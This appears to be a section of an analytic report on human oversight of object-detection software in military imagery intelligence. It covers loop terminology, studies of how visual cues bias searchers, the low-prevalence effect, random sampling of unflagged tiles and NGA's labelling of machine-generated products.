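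Lindenbaum and colleagues also proposed using software to check the analysts by flagging features they had overlooked. This does not fit naturally on the ten-level list, where the computer only helps or replaces the person. It fits better into a 1987 scheme, recounted by Gawron, in which Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airliners, separated how much a computer monitors from how much it controls. Software that points out three vehicles an analyst missed after she has searched an image does a great deal of monitoring but takes over none of her work.

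### In, on and out of the loop

The debate about autonomous weapons has long used simpler terms, which now appear in discussions of all kinds of AI. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when exceptions arise, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person out of the loop does none of these.

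Writers use "in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. On that reading, a contractor who labeled trucks in training images two years ago could arguably count as in the loop when the software reports trucks today.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output appears, the person is in the loop. If the output appears anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop. The boundary falls between levels 5 and 6 of the old list. Baum and Laux argue that the person has a different kind of role on each side of it, although the list presents the change as one more step.

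Baum and Laux also separate switches by when the person can act. An analyst may watch detections arrive and delete a bad one before anyone uses it, review last week's detections and ask for the model to be retrained, or set limits beforehand, such as the detection threshold. They count choosing the threshold as involvement only if someone can look at the results and revise the choice. If an engineer fixes it at installation and leaves, the choice is part of the system's design.

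The degree of oversight also depends on which process one considers. In the search from the previous section, with 100 launchers among 100,000 image tiles, the loose threshold flags 1,089 tiles and misses 10 launchers. An analyst who must confirm every flag is in the loop for those 1,089 tiles, about 1% of the total. The software reports nothing for the other 98,911, including those with the missed launchers, and everyone downstream will read that as "nothing there" even though no analyst has reviewed it.

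### An image and a dot

Even for the flagged tiles, a human can be in the loop in very different ways. Suppose the software marks a crane lorry as a missile launcher with a score of 0.83, and two units handle the detection differently.

In the first unit, an analyst has the full image open. She can compare the proportions of the lorry's cab and folded arm with a launcher's, and see that it stands beside a half-built warehouse. She can also pull up last week's picture, which shows the same lorry lifting roof beams, so she rejects the detection.

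In the second unit, a watch officer has two buttons and a map with a dot labelled "launcher". The officer can catch an error that contradicts something else on the map, such as a launcher in the middle of a reservoir or inside a friendly base. But the officer can't tell from the map whether the object is a launcher, a crane lorry or a shed, and would approve the detection in each case.

Both people are in the loop by any of the definitions above, both are gates, and both sit at level 5. They differ on the other half of Baum and Laux's scheme, which is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the machine. Baum and Laux call a case "complementary" if the person could, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already marked. They call it "hybrid" if the judgement depends on what the machine supplies, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries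 only through a computer-generated overlay. The watch officer's case is hybrid, because the officer's belief that a launcher is there comes entirely from the dot. Baum and Laux warn that oversight requires an ability to assess that is at least partly independent of the system, and that this kind of dependence erodes it.

The analyst needs about three hours to review the 1,089 flags, while the officer, at one second per dot, finishes in 18 minutes. But unless the map contradicts some of the dots, the officer approves all 1,089 and passes them on, though only 90 are launchers.

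There is still a reasonable argument for the dot. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, holds that people can oversee narrow software because they don't have to check its workings. Testers have already measured its accuracy on a well-defined task, so the person overseeing it only has to judge whether the output makes sense in the wider situation. A watch officer who knows that a convoy passed that way an hour ago may judge this better than an analyst who knows only the picture. But the argument depends on the accuracy figure being right for tonight's terrain and weather. Detectors often do much worse in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and the officer has no way to notice if the figure no longer applies.

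The two cases also differ in responsibility. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" require, among other things, that someone can trace what a system did to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. The analyst meets that condition. The officer could have influenced the outcome but does not meet the condition, because the officer understood only that there was a dot.

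A degree of oversight must specify which of the software's errors the person could find from the evidence in view, in the time available, and then stop. It is safer to count false alarms and misses separately. In the example, the analyst with the image open could catch 999 of the software's 1,009 errors, or 99 per cent, but the other ten are all missile launchers that the software missed.

### Approving and overseeing

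Baum and Laux go further and argue that a gatekeeper, as such, is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a process consciously and intervene to reduce the AI's risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. On their account this is always a switch's role, because a person whose click the process needs in order to run is part of the process. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them satisfies a rule requiring human participation but provides no oversight.

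Baum and Laux use European law to illustrate the difference. The EU's data-protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a mere gate can satisfy that rule. The EU's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a nominal person in the loop.

Not everyone has adopted this vocabulary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published five months later, still treats a human in the loop as a common form of oversight, and observes that products which ask users for permission as they work blur the line between user and overseer. The analyst who rejected the crane lorry does seem to have been overseeing the software. Baum and Laux allow one person to both keep a process moving and oversee it, but they warn that the roles conflict, because the person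 who keeps the process moving has reasons not to stop it and is likely to grow used to its output. Whichever terms are used, an approval step is not evidence of oversight until someone shows what the approver can find.

When the only available overseer is also the gate, Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent person further back and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the operator's judgement and an outside benchmark. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Baum and Laux co-wrote, describes what the second person would do. It separates a task layer, where people do the job with the AI, from an oversight layer, where other people watch the job being done.

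Gaube and colleagues give a worked example that comes close to imagery analysis. Software marks suspected bleeding on a head scan and gives a probability, and a radiologist reviews the marks and makes the diagnosis. The radiologist is in the task layer, while the oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits the decisions and a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's performance. In a military unit, the analyst who confirms detections would be doing the task, and whoever samples her confirmations and the tiles she never saw would be overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues are not fully consistent, since elsewhere they count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as exercising oversight in real time. Their more useful point may be that oversight has to be deliberate, which means someone must assign it, train people for it and give them the time.

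A person can be well placed and well prepared to oversee a system and still have no effect on it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed a teaching chatbot's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor was supposed to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything, and this doubt persisted after the researchers improved the interface. They had some reason to doubt, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first, and the team used it to update the chatbot only once. The study covered only eight tutors in one course, and a wrong answer about statistics is less serious than a missed launcher. But an analyst who reports the same false alarm every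 week, while approval rules prevent any update to the model, is in much the same position.

### Objections to level schemes, and a defence

A more basic complaint is that levels are the wrong kind of description. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that a family of approaches to dividing work between people and machines all use levels of autonomy as the benchmark. They would start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part.

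Suppose the software reports no launchers in a valley, but cloud covered a third of the valley when the satellite passed. An analyst who knows about the cloud will ask for a radar image, and one who does not will report the valley clear. The software does the same share of the work in both cases, so every level scheme gives them the same score. The cases differ in whether the software passes on information the analyst needs.

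Practitioners have also criticized levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes how several airlines defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy in their policies, then revised those policies after experience in training and flying. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit a ranking from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

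Imagery software is just as untidy. An analyst may have the detector on, change detection off because of fresh snow, and a language model summarising last month's reports. Giving each function its own level solves part of this problem, but Jamieson and Skraaning respond that, with enough separate scales, one ends up describing each system individually and predicting nothing. They also point out that most of the experiments behind the predictions used students on laboratory tasks.

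Their article was one of several responses to a paper by David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University who works on levels of automation himself. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports some of the criticisms Kaber collected, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". That is true, and the watch officer with the dot is an example.

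In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the scheme he helped write, arguing that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some places and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. According to slides on a NASA training site, a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when the automation works and larger problems when it fails. The slides suggest that transparency can reduce the problems without giving up the benefits, because it keeps people aware of the situation.

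The two sides use a scale for different purposes. Engineers designing a control room want to predict what will happen if they automate one more task, and Jamieson and Skraaning have good grounds for doubting that a level on a scale lets them do so. Showing what an analyst has stopped doing takes only a description, and the four functions provide a good one.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disputes a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" and cites a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that found levels of autonomy "unproductive" for planning development. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than by hand.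 He also identifies extremes where designs fail, and his example of excessive automation is the 737 MAX. Boeing left the plane's automatic flight-control software out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* takes nearly the opposite view of general-purpose AI, which it regards as automating the analysis itself. Police forces hope to save the time this takes and still have a person judge the results properly. The paper calls the combination incoherent, because judging the results properly takes the time, attention and expertise that the software was supposed to free up.

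Which of them is right depends on whether checking takes less time than doing the work. For false alarms it takes far less. Searching all 100,000 tiles by hand at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, while checking the 1,089 flags takes about three. A unit can therefore automate the search and keep firm control over what it reports, which is Shneiderman's case, provided the analyst has the image and not just the dot.

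To be sure of finding the ten launchers the software missed, someone would have to open the other 98,911 tiles, which would take about 275 hours and cancel the time saved by using the software. A unit could instead open one in every hundred of those tiles at random, which would take a little under three hours per search. It would need about a hundred searches to find ten missed launchers, enough for a rough estimate of how many the software was missing, and by then the software would have missed about a thousand.

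## The person as analyst

At the analysis stage, a person opens the imagery, judges what it shows and means, and is accountable for that judgement. Software may draw boxes around objects or count them. The stage ends when the person starts examining the software's output instead of the image, which can happen without any change in equipment.

Suppose an analyst opens the depot photograph and finds forty boxes already drawn on it. If she searches the whole picture, including the parts with no boxes, she is doing analysis and the boxes are suggestions. If she only checks that each box holds a truck, she is supervising. A colleague who predicts an offensive from the number forty without opening the photograph is not doing imagery analysis, even if he is right, because he cannot say whether the trucks are real. Answering for a judgement means being able to explain it later from the evidence,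 so an analyst who reports forty trucks should be able to point to the shadows and spacing that convinced her.

### What a judgement must contain

American intelligence agencies, including NGA, have a written standard for this, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. In the depot case, the directive would require the analyst to describe her sources and their weaknesses, such as the age of the photograph and the possibility that the enemy is staging the scene. She must distinguish what the picture shows from what she assumes and what she concludes. If her conclusion depends on the trucks being loaded, she must say so and explain what follows if they are empty. She must also assess plausible alternative explanations, name signs that would change her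 mind, and tell readers whether her view has changed since the last report.

The Directive fixes the words for likelihood:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
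| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported the judgement is, so the Directive forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. An analyst could write that an attack from the depot is unlikely, and then, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence in this because cloud hid the northern half.

A detection score measures neither the likelihood of an analytic judgment nor the confidence behind it. A score of 0.83 falls within the range for "very likely", but it reflects only the pixels, so it would be the same whether the photograph was taken this morning or last month. Analysts and agencies have also used the term "confidence" inconsistently, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers. The paper notes that the Directive did not define its confidence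 levels.

The Directive also lets agencies adapt how they apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and timeline. An analyst typing into a drone crew's chat window will not set out alternative hypotheses. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that the judgements people act on most quickly probably include the fewest caveats.

### Finding and interpreting

Surveillance analysis involves finding objects and interpreting what their presence means. Mike Manzo, an intelligence director at the contractor General Dynamics, gave an example to C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in 2018. An analyst watching for North Korean missile launches knows that a launch needs a cleared space, a launcher vehicle and fuel trucks, and may bring people who are not normally there. Software can search the imagery for these things and alert her when enough of them appear. She then decides whether she is seeing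 a training exercise or preparations for a launch.

Some invented numbers show how much the two tasks differ. Suppose a missile unit drove its launcher and fuel trucks to a clearing on 20 days last year and fired a missile on two of them. The software found the vehicles every time. If it finds them again today, the chance of a launch is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, which counts as very unlikely under the Directive. Now suppose that on two of the 20 days the government had also warned ships to avoid a patch of sea, once before a launch and once before an exercise. If the government has issued a warning today, the chance is 1 in 2. The image is the same in both cases, and a better detector would not improve the estimate. Estimates based on two launches are also very shaky, which is what a statement of low confidence is meant to convey.

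Detection and judgement are not perfectly separate. Software can find people in a clearing, but only someone who knows the place can tell whether they are normally there. Calling a long vehicle a launcher when it might be a crane lorry is also a judgement, made from a few hundred pixels. An analyst who writes "launcher present" as a fact is using one judgement as evidence for the next.

### Can software do the interpreting?

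NGA staff and a colleague at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, summed up this distinction in the 2020 essay *Human-On-The-Loop*. Arthur, Ayers and colleagues wrote that "We can automate the 'GEO' but we cannot automate the 'INT'". "GEO" is locating things on the earth, and "INT" is the intelligence drawn from them. They argued that an image is only the start of the work. Over months, an analyst builds a mental picture of an area and adds to it from intercepted messages, informants' reports, and knowledge of geography, engineering, history and many other subjects.

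The "geo" half of the slogan overstated what software can do, since detectors still struggle with snow, netting and small objects, while the "int" half now seems to understate it. Much of the general knowledge on the list is written down, and language models have trained on enormous amounts of it. Given a written description of the clearing, a current model will readily offer launch, exercise and decoy as explanations and suggest checking for warnings to shipping. A model's lack of access to last week's pictures and to intercepts is more a problem of engineering and secrecy than a limit of the software.

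Models may still rely too little on the image itself. A model that leans on the wording of the question, as many did in Fu and colleagues' tests, will tend to answer "exercise" because most such scenes are exercises. Models also get little feedback on their interpretations. Developers can count the trucks in a picture and correct the software thousands of times, but two launches a year give them little to train or test on, and an adversary's intentions often never come to light. Human analysts have the same shortage, so this does not show that they interpret better. Public tests mostly measure whether models can identify and locate what is in an overhead image, so they cannot settle whether people or models are better at interpretation.

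Arthur and colleagues made two further arguments that do not depend on how good the software is. First, they expect analysts who look at less imagery to become less sensitive to faint signs. They compare analysts to London taxi drivers, who have more grey matter than bus drivers in a brain region used for navigation. This is plausible, but the evidence is an analogy. Second, they imagine a ship lost because an automatically updated chart contained an unknown bias, and ask whom anyone would blame. They leave the question open, but at the analysis stage the blame would fall on the analyst who signed the report, because that analyst saw the image.

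### What a box does to attention

Software that only marks objects leaves the analyst with the whole picture, but experiments suggest that the marks change where people look and how sure they feel.

The test closest to imagery analysis is in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), where 12 volunteers searched radar images for a Scud missile launcher. Every image contained the launcher, a German truck that resembled it and a communications van. Each volunteer saw 180 images without marks and the same 180 with four boxes on each, placed by real detection software. In a third of the marked images, all four boxes were on empty ground. The volunteers could switch the boxes off and could choose any point in the image.

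On average the boxes made no difference. The volunteers found the launcher 79 per cent of the time with and without them, and took about five and a half seconds either way. The average concealed large differences, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| What the boxes marked | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Among scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
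| Empty ground only | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and similar truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

Wrong boxes did no harm on open ground, where people could see the launcher for themselves, and seem to have done the most harm near trees, where people needed help. Part of that apparent harm may come from the images instead. The unmarked row averages all 180 images, but the "empty ground" row covers only the 60 in which the software had missed every vehicle, and people may have found those harder too.

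The effect on confidence is easier to trust because the comparison uses the same images. In scenes with scattered trees, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale when boxes were present, while their accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. An analyst who felt surer because of the boxes would make stronger claims in a report without having better evidence.

False alarms also limit the benefit. See and colleagues describe a 1986 radar experiment in which people designated 67 per cent of targets correctly without help. They reached 90 per cent when software added one false alarm to each image, but only 67 per cent when it added three. In another experiment that See and colleagues review, people with software support were more accurate but took about 25 per cent longer, perhaps because they stopped to read the extra information.

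In all these studies, people looked for the kind of object that the software marked. Another danger is that people will miss something important that the software does not mark. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and search for camouflaged targets. The display pointed to some targets, and its pointers were right either always or three-quarters of the time. The pointers helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

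Both effects shrank when the pointers were less reliable. Yeh (2000) likewise reported in her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that people noticed unexpected targets near a marked object more often when the marking was only partly reliable. People who know the marks can be wrong presumably keep looking around. If so, a better detector could make its users more likely to miss whatever it was not built to find.

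Later studies have had mixed success in reproducing the harm. Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, built a video game in which players watched over a scene and clicked on threats, while software marked the common threats but never the rare ones. In the first experiment, the rare threat kept reappearing, and marking the common ones caused no clear rise in misses, though the results leaned that way. In the second, each player met the rare threat only once, and players with marks missed it more often than players without. The third repeated the second in virtual reality, and accurate marks again led to more misses. The first experiment probably differed because a rare threat that keeps reappearing soon stops being unexpected.

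*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments on a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality simulation. People looked for a routine target, which software sometimes marked, and a less expected, higher-priority target, which it never marked. Marking the routine target made searches much faster, by roughly one standard deviation in each experiment, and reduced errors. In all three experiments, people missed the higher-priority target more often when the routine one was marked, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With the experiments pooled, the plausible range for this difference was from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more. Warden notes that the higher-priority target appeared too rarely for a precise estimate.

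In the US Army study *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers in virtual reality judged from a man's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, and also reported civilians who appeared in nearby windows. The approaching man was marked with a box in some trials, a soft glow in others, and nothing in the rest. The marking made little difference to how well soldiers judged him or noticed the civilians. However, the soldiers had orders to watch for civilians, so the study provides little evidence about how marking affects people's ability to notice things they don't expect. The glow was a version of an idea from Kneusel and Mozer's *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016), which proposed it because experts typically reject hard boxes drawn on their images.

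It is therefore well established that marking expected objects helps when the marks are mostly right. Marking probably also makes people more likely to miss unmarked objects, but the size of this effect is uncertain, and it seems greatest for rare, unexpected objects. None of the experiments on unmarked objects used satellite photographs, and an analyst with ten minutes for one image may do better than a player with seconds. But boxes around thirty cargo ships in a port could draw the analyst's attention away from one modified launcher on the quay that the software has no label for.

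### Studies of analysts at work

*Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics* (Paul, Fendley and Gibbs, 2013) uses interviews with people who knew the job to map, step by step, what an analyst does during drone and wide-area video missions. It models four missions, which are scanning a road for bombs, sweeping a rural area for bombs, watching over a convoy, and learning the routines of a person or place (a "pattern of life" mission). For each step, it lists the mental demands and the biases likely to affect it.

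Their account shows that little of the judgement happens at one screen. Units across a region send in requests for information, and staff merge them into a common set of questions, so the analyst does not see a commander's request in its original words. During the mission, a supervisor passes information between the analysts and the officer in charge, who is also talking to the pilot. The questions are abstract, such as whether a convoy is in danger, while the data consists of pixels that move or change colour. Paul and colleagues call this distance a semantic gap, which the analyst must close by interpreting the data. Merging the requests may widen the gap, because an analyst who knows that a convoy leaves on Tuesday will look at a parked lorry differently from one told only to "report vehicles".

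Paul and colleagues also write that analysts spend 80 per cent of their time discovering items of interest in imagery. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez reported an estimate by Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, that analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places everyone is already watching, and less than a tenth on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places. She wanted software to take over the familiar work so that people could focus on the unfamiliar. That would also remove much of the routine looking that Arthur and colleagues argue analysts need to maintain their skill. Neither side offered measurements of what analysts lose or gain.

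Kalweit said that her workforce welcomed help "especially for monitoring the mundane", such as detecting changes and identifying objects. Analysts also wanted software to suggest alternative explanations that they could test with colleagues. She expected friction if the software presented a conclusion about what a scene meant. The analysts' wish for suggestions fits well with the Directive's requirement to generate alternatives, which a tired analyst may skip. But Kalweit was a manager describing her staff, and people may resist giving up interpretation because they value it, whether or not they do it better than software.

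The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, which helped the Pentagon design Smart Sensor, software that lets a drone carry out surveillance missions by itself, consulted operators and analysts more systematically. Between late 2021 and mid-2022, its researchers held sessions with groups of 17, 11, 22 and 33 people, including pilots, sensor operators and imagery analysts, and asked how much automation they would trust on each task of a mission. Users wanted to keep some tasks manual and accepted various levels of automation for others. The published summary does not name the tasks, so it cannot be used to confirm Kalweit's account.

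The same project proposed showing users a "competency" measure beside the usual confidence score. This measure would take into account how much the software had been trained on the particular task. An analyst looking at a snowy valley could then see that a detection scored 0.83 and that the software had been trained on hardly any images of snow.

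## The person as supervisor

At the supervision stage, software examines all the imagery first, and a person checks its output. In the launcher search, the supervisor receives the 1,089 tiles that the software flagged out of 100,000. She confirms the launchers, rejects the crane lorries, corrects wrong labels and investigates any vehicle the software could not identify. She also has to notice if the software starts to fail, perhaps after the first snowfall, and tell the people who maintain it.

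Judging a flagged tile is much like analysis, because the supervisor has the evidence in front of her. But any missed launchers are in the unflagged tiles, which she doesn't see unless someone arranges for her to review them.

### Images that nobody opens

A very careful analyst might switch off the boxes, search every image in her queue from corner to corner, and write down her evidence for each launcher she reports. But if the queue contains only images in which the software found something, she never sees the others. She treats each image exactly as she would at the analysis stage, but her role has changed because the software now filters what she sees.

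A person who reviews images selected by software is an analyst or a supervisor depending on what she reports. If she reports a launcher in a particular clearing, she has made the judgement herself and can defend it from the image. To report that a valley contains no launchers, she has to rely on the software for every image of the valley that she did not open. The search as a whole is therefore at the supervision stage, but nobody is supervising the software's decisions to leave images out.

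Analysts left most imagery unopened long before software filtered it. When a manager assigned an analyst five airfields, anyone could see from the list that nobody had looked at a sixth. Filtering software leaves out images in which it found nothing, so people who read the report are likely to take an omission as evidence that nothing was there.

A ranked list can have the same effect. Suppose the software ranks 5,000 images by how suspicious they look, and the analyst works down the list. If she reviews them all, the ranking has changed only the order, and she is still doing analysis. But if her shift ends at image 400, the ranking has in effect determined which 4,600 images nobody examines. Supervision begins when the software's assessment of what an image contains determines whether a person will look at it.

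The filter also removes things the software was not set up to find. Maven mainly searches for specific objects, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in the interview that he worried most about threats his analysts might miss. He hoped the next versions would detect anomalies, such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a weapons plant that had suddenly become busy or quiet. Until they do, analysts may not open an image that clearly shows an unfamiliar kind of launcher.

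### What a random check can find

The obvious remedy is to open some of the unflagged tiles at random. At the loose threshold there are 98,911 of them, and 10 contain launchers. Each of those launchers has a chance of about 1 in 99 of being in a random sample of 1,000 tiles, so the sample will contain 0.1 launchers on average. For a sample of *n* tiles, the chance of finding at least one launcher is roughly 1 − (1 − *n* ÷ 98,911)¹⁰. At ten seconds a tile, the figures are:

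| Unflagged tiles opened | Time | Launchers found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 14 hours | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.0 | 66% |
| 25,600 | 71 hours | 2.6 | 95% |
| 98,911 | 275 hours | 10 | 100% |

It therefore takes about nine eight-hour shifts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one launcher. These figures also hold only if the person opening the tiles never overlooks a launcher.

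The unit can learn very little from an empty sample. If the unflagged tiles held 297 launchers instead of 10, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in twenty. With 297 missed, the software would have found 90 of 387 launchers, a recall of 23 per cent. A supervisor who spends nearly three hours on a check and finds nothing therefore cannot confidently tell whether the software finds nine launchers in ten or fewer than one in four.

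The unit could add up its results over many searches, but a hundred nightly searches take more than three months. In that time the season changes, the enemy may buy new netting, and the developers may replace the model. The earlier results then reflect outdated conditions or an outdated model.

Opening the tiles that scored just below the threshold finds many more missed launchers than opening the same number at random. At the strict threshold, the 919 tiles with the next-highest scores contain 20 of the 30 missed launchers, while a random 919 would contain about 0.3. But a launcher under good netting may score as low as an empty field, and this check would then miss it. A unit also cannot estimate its overall miss rate from those tiles alone.

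Other intelligence can also suggest where to look. If an intercepted message places a launcher in a valley that the software reported clear, checking the image tiles of that valley tests the software on a case that matters. Units can also plant images of known launchers in the workflow, so they can count misses without searching thousands of empty tiles.

### Why rare errors are hard to see

Even when a launcher turns up in the random check, the person may overlook it. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

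*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 40 to 60 per cent of images held a target and searches in which 1 to 30 per cent did. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. But when targets were rarer, people wanted much more evidence before saying that one was there, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Miss rates in this kind of experiment can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

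The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, since the smaller studies reported the most extreme results and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Few of the experiments tested frequencies below 1 per cent, whereas in the random check only one tile in about 9,900 holds a launcher. Larger gaps in frequency were associated with larger shifts, so there is little reason to expect people to do better when launchers are this rare.

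The effect also applies to the queue of flagged tiles, because the threshold determines how common launchers are in it. At the strict threshold, 41 per cent of the flagged tiles hold a launcher, much as in the experiments with frequent targets. At the loose threshold, only 8 per cent do. If the supervisor wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the launchers in the strict queue and 30 per cent in the loose one, in line with the experiments, she confirms 63 of 70 launchers at the strict threshold and 63 of 90 at the loose one. She therefore works two and a half hours longer at the loose threshold without confirming any more launchers. The real loss may be smaller, since judging an object marked by a box is easier than searching a whole picture. Still, a unit that lowers the threshold to catch more launchers should check how many the supervisor then confirms.

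Better software creates the opposite problem. If 99 of every 100 flags are real, false alarms are rare, and the supervisor has good reason to expect the next flag to be real too. By the same logic, she will probably want strong evidence before rejecting one. This reasoning goes beyond what the experiments tested, but it suggests that a person may catch a smaller share of the software's errors as the software makes fewer of them.

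Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions should help more than telling people to be less strict about what counts as a target. If people instead miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence, changing what they expect to see should help more.

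Feedback makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received feedback after every image became stricter than people who received none, probably because being told repeatedly that there was no target taught them to expect none. A supervisor seldom finds out whether a rejected tile really held a crane lorry, so the laboratory results may overstate her strictness, but she also has little chance to learn from her mistakes.

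Drone video adds a further difficulty because a launcher may drive under trees while the supervisor is looking at something else, whereas a satellite photograph stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between older vigilance research, which used signals that appeared briefly, and medical screening, where people can look at an image for as long as they like.

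*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including pairing people and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but the bursts also produced more false alarms.

### Machine-generated products

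In 2025 NGA began putting a standard label on intelligence products made by software. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth describes a border that reads "machine-generated GEOINT", with a matrix showing whether software examined the image (exploitation) or disseminated the product. Software fills in the matrix for each product. Whitworth said commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed this information so they could ask further questions.

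The matrix usefully distinguishes automated distribution from automated exploitation. If software only distributed the product, an analyst may have examined the depot photograph and counted the trucks, and the reader can trust the count as much as before. If software did the exploitation, perhaps nobody has checked that the trucks are real. A product that nobody checks before or after its release is not at the supervision stage. The label leaves any checking to the reader, who may be a commander with the report but not the image.

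As Whitworth described it, the label would not reveal the filtering problem. If an analyst examined 90 launchers by hand in images that software had chosen, her report would seem to need no label, because she did the exploitation herself. A reader would have no sign that software had cleared the rest of the region. NGA did not release the template, so it may record more than he mentioned.

Whitworth also said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may have to "accept that a human needs to double check". These exceptions could cover most of what the agency does, because Whitworth (2025) had described warning, targeting and safety as its core work in a keynote about two weeks earlier, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. He may have meant that routine products can go out unchecked until someone wants to use one for targeting or warning, but a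 routine report of an empty valley can later become part of a warning judgement.

His successor, Bredenkamp, promised in May 2026 that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense. That promise does not cover a launcher that the software misses, because a missed launcher never leads to a decision.

### How far practice has moved

In June 2026, Rear Adm. Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described an analyst's routine, according to MeriTalk. The first step is to run computer vision on the imagery, he said, and the computer is already "helping me to know which images to look at." The analyst then works out what the image means, and NGA feeds the analyst's observations back into its AI systems.

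Pierson seems to contradict him. Her paper, which covers events up to 7 January 2026, finds that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to scan imagery, identify objects and assess change. She attributes this partly to accountability, since analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to military action and have little guidance on how much weight a detection score should carry in a report. They therefore treat the software as advisory and confirm its findings themselves, which she regards as sensible risk management under the present rules.

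Baker's and Pierson's accounts differ partly because Baker spoke about one agency and Pierson about the whole of American intelligence and defence. They also describe different work. Software can choose which images come up first while people still find, count and interpret the objects in them by hand. NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told a House subcommittee in March that automated tools do about 30 per cent of "basic analytic work". He did not define the term, but by his figure people still do most of it. Progress in the five months between Baker's and Pierson's accounts may also explain some of the difference, though in July NGA was still seeking better change-detection tools, according to MeriTalk.

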